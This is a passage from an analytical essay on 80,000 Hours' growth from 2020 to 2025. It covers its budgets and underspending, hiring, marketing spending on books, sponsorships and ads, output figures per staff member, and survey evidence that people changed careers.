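Despite the disruption, 80,000 Hours planned in March 2023 to keep growing fast. The two public versions of its review give different budgets, both excluding marketing. The website version gives a "baseline" of $8.8 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024, with 12 more staff in 2023. The EA Forum version gives "provisional expansion budgets" of $10 million and $15.5 million, with 11 more staff. It originally gave $12 million and $17 million, but staff cut those figures three weeks after posting them. The two versions probably differ mostly because one gives a baseline and the other an expansion budget, since the website version adds that 80,000 Hours would like to raise more than its baseline.

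Actual spending fell well short of either version. 80,000 Hours spent $9.06 million in 2023, including marketing. If marketing cost about as much as in 2022, everything else came to roughly $6.4 million, or 73% of the baseline. In 2024 it spent $10.38 million, of which $2.83 million went on marketing. The remaining $7.55 million was a little over half of the baseline. Staff had already set a lower total budget of $12.57 million for 2024, but they underspent that too. Staff costs were $4.69 million instead of the budgeted $5.85 million, which accounted for just over half of the underspend.

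Slow hiring and the long wait for a permanent chief executive seem to explain the reduced expansion in 2023 better than the loss of FTX's billions. In March 2023 staff expected the funding landscape to limit what they could raise, but income that year was $17.8 million, by far the highest in the organisation's history. Open Philanthropy's database lists five grants for 2023, totalling $15.9 million. When 80,000 Hours appealed to the public in December 2023, it mentioned "reduced expansion" that year and sought funds only up to the middle of 2024, so that the next chief executive could shape the longer-term plans. It asked for $1.2 million, the last fifth of its general budget for nine months, as Open Philanthropy had already covered the rest.

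Hiring has sped up since. In its update on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported reaching 50 primary staff. Operations was the largest team, with 15 people, and had taken over work that Effective Ventures used to do. The count of 50 is for a single date and excludes contractors, so the closest earlier comparison is the core team of 25 in December 2022.

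## What did the larger team and the marketing money produce?

Between 2020 and 2022, use of the podcast, the job board and the advising service grew much faster than the staff. Much of that growth came in 2021, before most of the new staff had arrived and before 80,000 Hours spent much on marketing. But the website lost readers that year. The figures below come from the review that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025.

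| Output | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 |
| Job board vacancies | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 221,906 | 431,602 |
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 195,902 | 275,194 |
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 2,835,435 | 4,585,338 |
| Hours spent on the website | 108,737 | 86,822 | 119,649 |
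| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,337 | 170,725 | 279,037 |

Advising calls nearly tripled in 2021, while the whole organisation grew by only about one FTE. The pause in headhunting that January probably gave the one-on-one team more time for calls, and the number of advisers was growing. The team had also missed its target for calls in 2020, so the comparison is with a weak year. Users seem to have found the calls as useful as before, rating them on average 5.91 out of 7 in 2020, 5.98 in 2021 and 5.88 in 2022.

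By these figures, calls rose fivefold in two years, but 80,000 Hours reported only a threefold rise in its two-year review of March 2023. According to a general note in the 2025 review, some figures differ from earlier ones because tracking changed, but the note does not mention calls. By either figure, calls grew much faster than staff. In both reviews, podcast listening roughly doubled and job board clicks roughly tripled.

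The podcast team released 33 interviews in 2022, up from 24 in 2020, while subscribers to the main feed rose from about 32,000 to 61,000, so the larger audience explains more of the growth in listening than the extra episodes do. Applications for advising grew faster than calls, and the team went from 38 calls per 100 applications in 2021 to 25 in 2022. It was no longer short of applicants, though some of the new ones may have been less suitable. In 2025, 80,000 Hours said staffing was the main limit on advising's growth.

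### Why website use fell in 2021

Time spent on the website fell by 20% in 2021, partly because 2020 had been unusually good. Koehler explained under 80000_Hours' post about the two-year review that an article with good news about COVID-19 went viral in spring 2020. Many other sites also gained readers while people were stuck at home. The timing supports this explanation. Time on the site in the second half of 2021 was only 6% lower than in the second half of 2020, so the drop in the first half must have been much more than 20%.

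The COVID traffic had also hidden an earlier, dramatic fall in use of the site's popular career guide. In 2019 staff had stopped updating the guide, marked its pages as out of date, and promoted a new series on "key ideas" in its place. They had expected to lose some readers, but thought the new series would be more accurate and do more good for those who read it. By 2023 Koehler was no longer sure this had been the right decision. In the 2022 user survey, more than a quarter of the people who had found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and then changed their plans named the old guide as an influence.

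The site also published little new material in 2021, because Koehler was rebuilding the team and because Wiblin, who had written its two most popular pieces of 2020, had moved to the podcast.

Neglecting the guide looks like the most avoidable of these causes. 80,000 Hours released a new edition in 2023, and newsletter sign-ups in the first month were 212% higher than in the month before. Over six months, weekly time on the site rose by about 30%, which is not far short of the 38% rise in 2022 that followed the big increase in marketing. (Marketing continued in 2023, so the guide may not deserve all the credit.)

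### How 80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on marketing

Bella Forristal, whom 80,000 Hours hired after its first outreach appointment failed, was the only member of the marketing staff until late November 2022, so she alone ran the early trials and most of the much larger campaign that followed. In its post on marketing, 80,000 Hours said outreach was attractive partly because it takes little staff time. It also said outreach can absorb more money fairly efficiently and quickly shows whether new people are signing up.

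The money went on:

- free books for people who joined the newsletter ($1.04 million)
- sponsored mentions by YouTubers and other content creators ($910,000)
- digital advertisements ($338,000)
- other marketing, such as promoting the podcast (about $360,000, the remainder).

Sponsorships brought in the most new subscribers, and one alone brought in about 18,000. Most of the advertisements targeted students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities, the group that staff thought had benefited most from the advice.

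80,000 Hours gave away 45,026 books in 2022, at roughly $23 each. Forristal thought most of the value came from people reading them, and saw the incentive to sign up as a bonus. In a survey of recipients, 89% said they had read at least some of their book and 38% said they had finished it. Forristal warned that both figures need adjusting down, because keen readers are more likely to answer and people may exaggerate. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours records that about 1,700 people got a book without joining the newsletter and about 3,250 clicked on incorrect instructions in an email. These errors were small for a programme of this size, and staff were not sure the first did any harm.

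About 167,000 people joined the newsletter in 2022, compared with 30,000 in 2021. The whole marketing budget works out to about $16 for each person who joined in 2022, but some of them would have joined anyway. If 30,000 would have, as in 2021, the other 137,000 cost about $18 each in additional spending. Many subscribers also leave, so the list grew by only about 108,000 during 2022, which makes the cost about $24 for each subscriber added to the total.

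All three figures exclude any benefit from the books themselves and from promoting the podcast, and none measures how many of the new subscribers might change careers. Staff had noticed that subscribers spent about twice as long on the website as other visitors, but a reader of the marketing post pointed out that people who already like the site may be more likely to subscribe. Forristal, as quoted on 80,000 Hours' forum page, agreed that this explained some of the difference but still thought the newsletter had a real effect, because visits to a page jumped whenever an issue linked to it.

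The search for subscribers also risked narrowing the audience. Many of the most successful sponsorships reached mostly male audiences, such as those of science and engineering YouTube channels. Forristal considered a channel's demographics when choosing sponsorships, but had so far not put diversity ahead of subscriber numbers.

### Did the marketing bring people to the website?

Time spent on the website in 2022 was only about 10% higher than in 2020, although marketing spending had grown more than tenfold in a single year, even excluding the books. Cillian Crosson raised this mismatch in the comments under 80,000 Hours' post and suggested several possible reasons, including diminishing returns and a delay between people first hearing of 80,000 Hours and using its site.

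Forristal replied that most of the spending had come late in the year. In the second half of 2022, time on the site was 59% higher than a year earlier and 50% higher than in the second half of 2020. The marketing was also meant to reach new people, and almost none of the money went to bringing existing users back. Time on the site tends to fall if nobody acts to raise it, because articles go out of date and search engines rank older pages lower.

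The figures for time on the site also exclude the books. Forristal estimated from a survey still being analysed that people had spent at least tens of thousands of hours reading them, and possibly more than 100,000. Even the lower estimate would be significant, since time on the website grew by only about 33,000 hours between 2021 and 2022.

These are good reasons not to judge the marketing by a full year of website use. The site had 1.98 million visits in the last quarter of 2022, a quarterly record at the time. FTX collapsed that quarter and EA was heavily covered in the news, but staff were confident from their internal data that outreach had caused the record.

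Forristal also conceded that people who came through marketing were, on average, less interested in the advice than people who found 80,000 Hours in other ways. Staff had compared the two groups and found this difference on almost every measure. The annual figures are consistent with it. In 2022 visits rose by 62% but hours by only 38%, so the average visit became about 15% shorter. Staff had allowed for the lower interest in their calculations and still thought the campaign worthwhile, provided it also brought in enough keen people.

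### Returns per staff member

In the two-year review, staff guessed that 80,000 Hours had continued to see diminishing returns in impact per staff member. Mayer repeated the point in a comment on 80,000 Hours' post, but did not know how large the fall was. Mayer also thought that marketing was significantly less cost-effective per dollar than the other work, though not necessarily per full-time-equivalent staff member.

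This appears to conflict with the output figures. From 2020 to 2022, the number of staff and contractors grew by 64%, while calls, clicks and podcast hours all at least doubled, so output per person rose in every programme except the website. The two are consistent if the additional calls and clicks were worth less than the earlier ones, or if staff gave little weight to these measures.

After 2022 the problem also appeared in the output figures. During the public appeal for funds in December 2023, a reader noted that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, but that only job board clicks had grown significantly. Staff replied that marketing spending, the best predictor of website use, had not risen much. They said the advising team had lost a manager and had put more effort into headhunting and call quality, and that some new recruits worked on internal systems, which would help only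 over time. They found changes in podcast listening harder to explain.

Their answer about the job board fit the case for hiring least well. The board was growing fastest, even though 80,000 Hours had cut the staff time spent on it. The 2025 review describes the same pattern over a longer period of two years, in which the team more than halved the staff time needed to run the board and doubled the clicks, partly by automating much of the work.

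Another reader asked why 80,000 Hours wanted to expand if it had admitted to diminishing returns. Staff replied that an extra person can add a lot even if they add less than the person before, and that better articles might do more good without anyone spending longer on the site. They still thought growth was well above the cost-effectiveness standard for similar organisations. This reasoning is sound, but when another reader asked for evidence, staff said that much of their data contained personal details or belonged to others, so outsiders could not check how far the returns had fallen.

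The complete figures for 2023 were somewhat better than those readers had seen in December, with website hours up 28% on 2022. By 2024, though, 80,000 Hours had 53% more staff and contractors than in 2022 but made 7% fewer advising calls. Podcast hours had risen by 36% and website hours by 31%, both more slowly than the number of staff and contractors. Job board clicks (up 123%), newsletter subscribers (up 102%) and advising applications (up 67%) had grown faster.

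In a comment on 80000_Hours (2025), *[Linkpost] 80,000 Hours review*, Vasco Grilo calculated that the cost of each hour people spent on the content rose from $14.90 in 2022 to about $18 in 2024. The calculation is a little unfair because it includes the cost of advising and the job board but none of the time people spend on them, and it leaves out most of the time that comes from paid marketing. The figure can also change quickly. By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on the content as in all of 2024, mostly because of a new video programme. That would make each hour look far cheaper, whether or not the viewers were likely to change careers.

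### Evidence that people changed careers

The most direct evidence from these years is the 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them as having made a plan change, and judged 19 of these cases most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive. Respondents most often named the website as the service that had mattered most.

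The 266 changes were about 40% more than the 188 similar changes that staff had tracked in 2020, but this does not show that impact grew by that much. The survey included people who had first come across 80,000 Hours years earlier, and staff made a particular effort to reach people they had helped. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, they promoted the survey widely, but also emailed everyone who had received advice and people who had credited the organisation with helping them get a job. Team leads wrote personally to people whom their programmes had helped. This is a sensible way to find plan changes, but the number found depends on how hard staff look. Also, 61% of respondents had already heard of EA when they encountered 80,000 Hours, so some of them might have made similar changes without it.

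Surveys by other organisations are more independent. In the 2022 EA Survey, 31% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among up to three factors that had done most to help them have an impact over the previous 12 months. Only personal contact with others in EA was named more often, at 41%. Open Philanthropy privately told 80,000 Hours about the results of its 2023 survey, which suggested that 80,000 Hours had helped a similar proportion of respondents in 2020–2022 as before, and probably a larger number of people. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours having kept pace with a growing field. But neither survey can separate the effect of new staff and marketing from that of articles and podcast episodes that already existed.

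Timing makes it harder still, because people take about two years on average to go from first hearing of 80,000 Hours to changing their career plans. Someone who saw a sponsored video in the autumn of 2022 would typically not change their plans until late 2024, long after the 2022 survey.

Staff had a longer follow-up for one small experiment, a set of social media advertisements they ran in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through the advertisements said it had changed their career plans in some way. At least one had moved into a career that staff were especially excited about. The experiment shows that advertising can reach such people, but it had no comparison group, and "in some way" is a much looser test than the one staff used in 2022.

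### The 2025 reassessment

By 2025, enough time had passed to judge the first big campaigns. 80,000 Hours had spent another $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships since the end of 2022. In its review that September, it wrote that the results had generally met or exceeded expectations. But an analysis in the second quarter suggested that the advertisements "are not attracting particularly promising users as cost effectively as we would like". 80,000 Hours planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into free channels, starting with video. It would continue the book giveaway, because the finding did not apply to the giveaway.

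The review does not give figures from the analysis, so it is hard to tell how poorly the advertisements performed. The finding concerns the risk that Forristal had identified in early 2023. Staff knew that the average new user was less interested, but bet that enough new users would be promising to justify the cost. For advertisements, at least, the results seem to have been worse than they had hoped.

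80,000 Hours said in its update on the second half of 2025 that the cuts were the main reason its newsletter was growing more slowly and its website visits had fallen. Much of the earlier growth had evidently depended on continued spending.

In December 2025, in a comment on the EA Forum post *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, the organisation's director of growth gave three reasons for not investing more in digital marketing. Staff who could plan and run campaigns were hard to find, and hundreds of hours of recruiting in 2024 had not led to a hire. Feedback on career changes was slow. Digital marketing also seemed perhaps less likely than other methods to find the people who would value the advice most.

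Either the retreat was short, or it was never as large as planned. A job advertisement from May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026), puts the marketing budget at around $2 million a year, twice the figure in the 2025 plan. It lists digital advertising and sponsorships with large YouTube channels as current work, and says the organisation wants to scale up quickly over the next few years. The growth team's stated aim is now "impact-adjusted engagement", according to 80,000 Hours' strategy page, whereas the 2022 campaign focused on newsletter sign-ups. The advertisement does not mention the 2025 analysis, but the role includes checking whether the results that advertising platforms report match what users later do.
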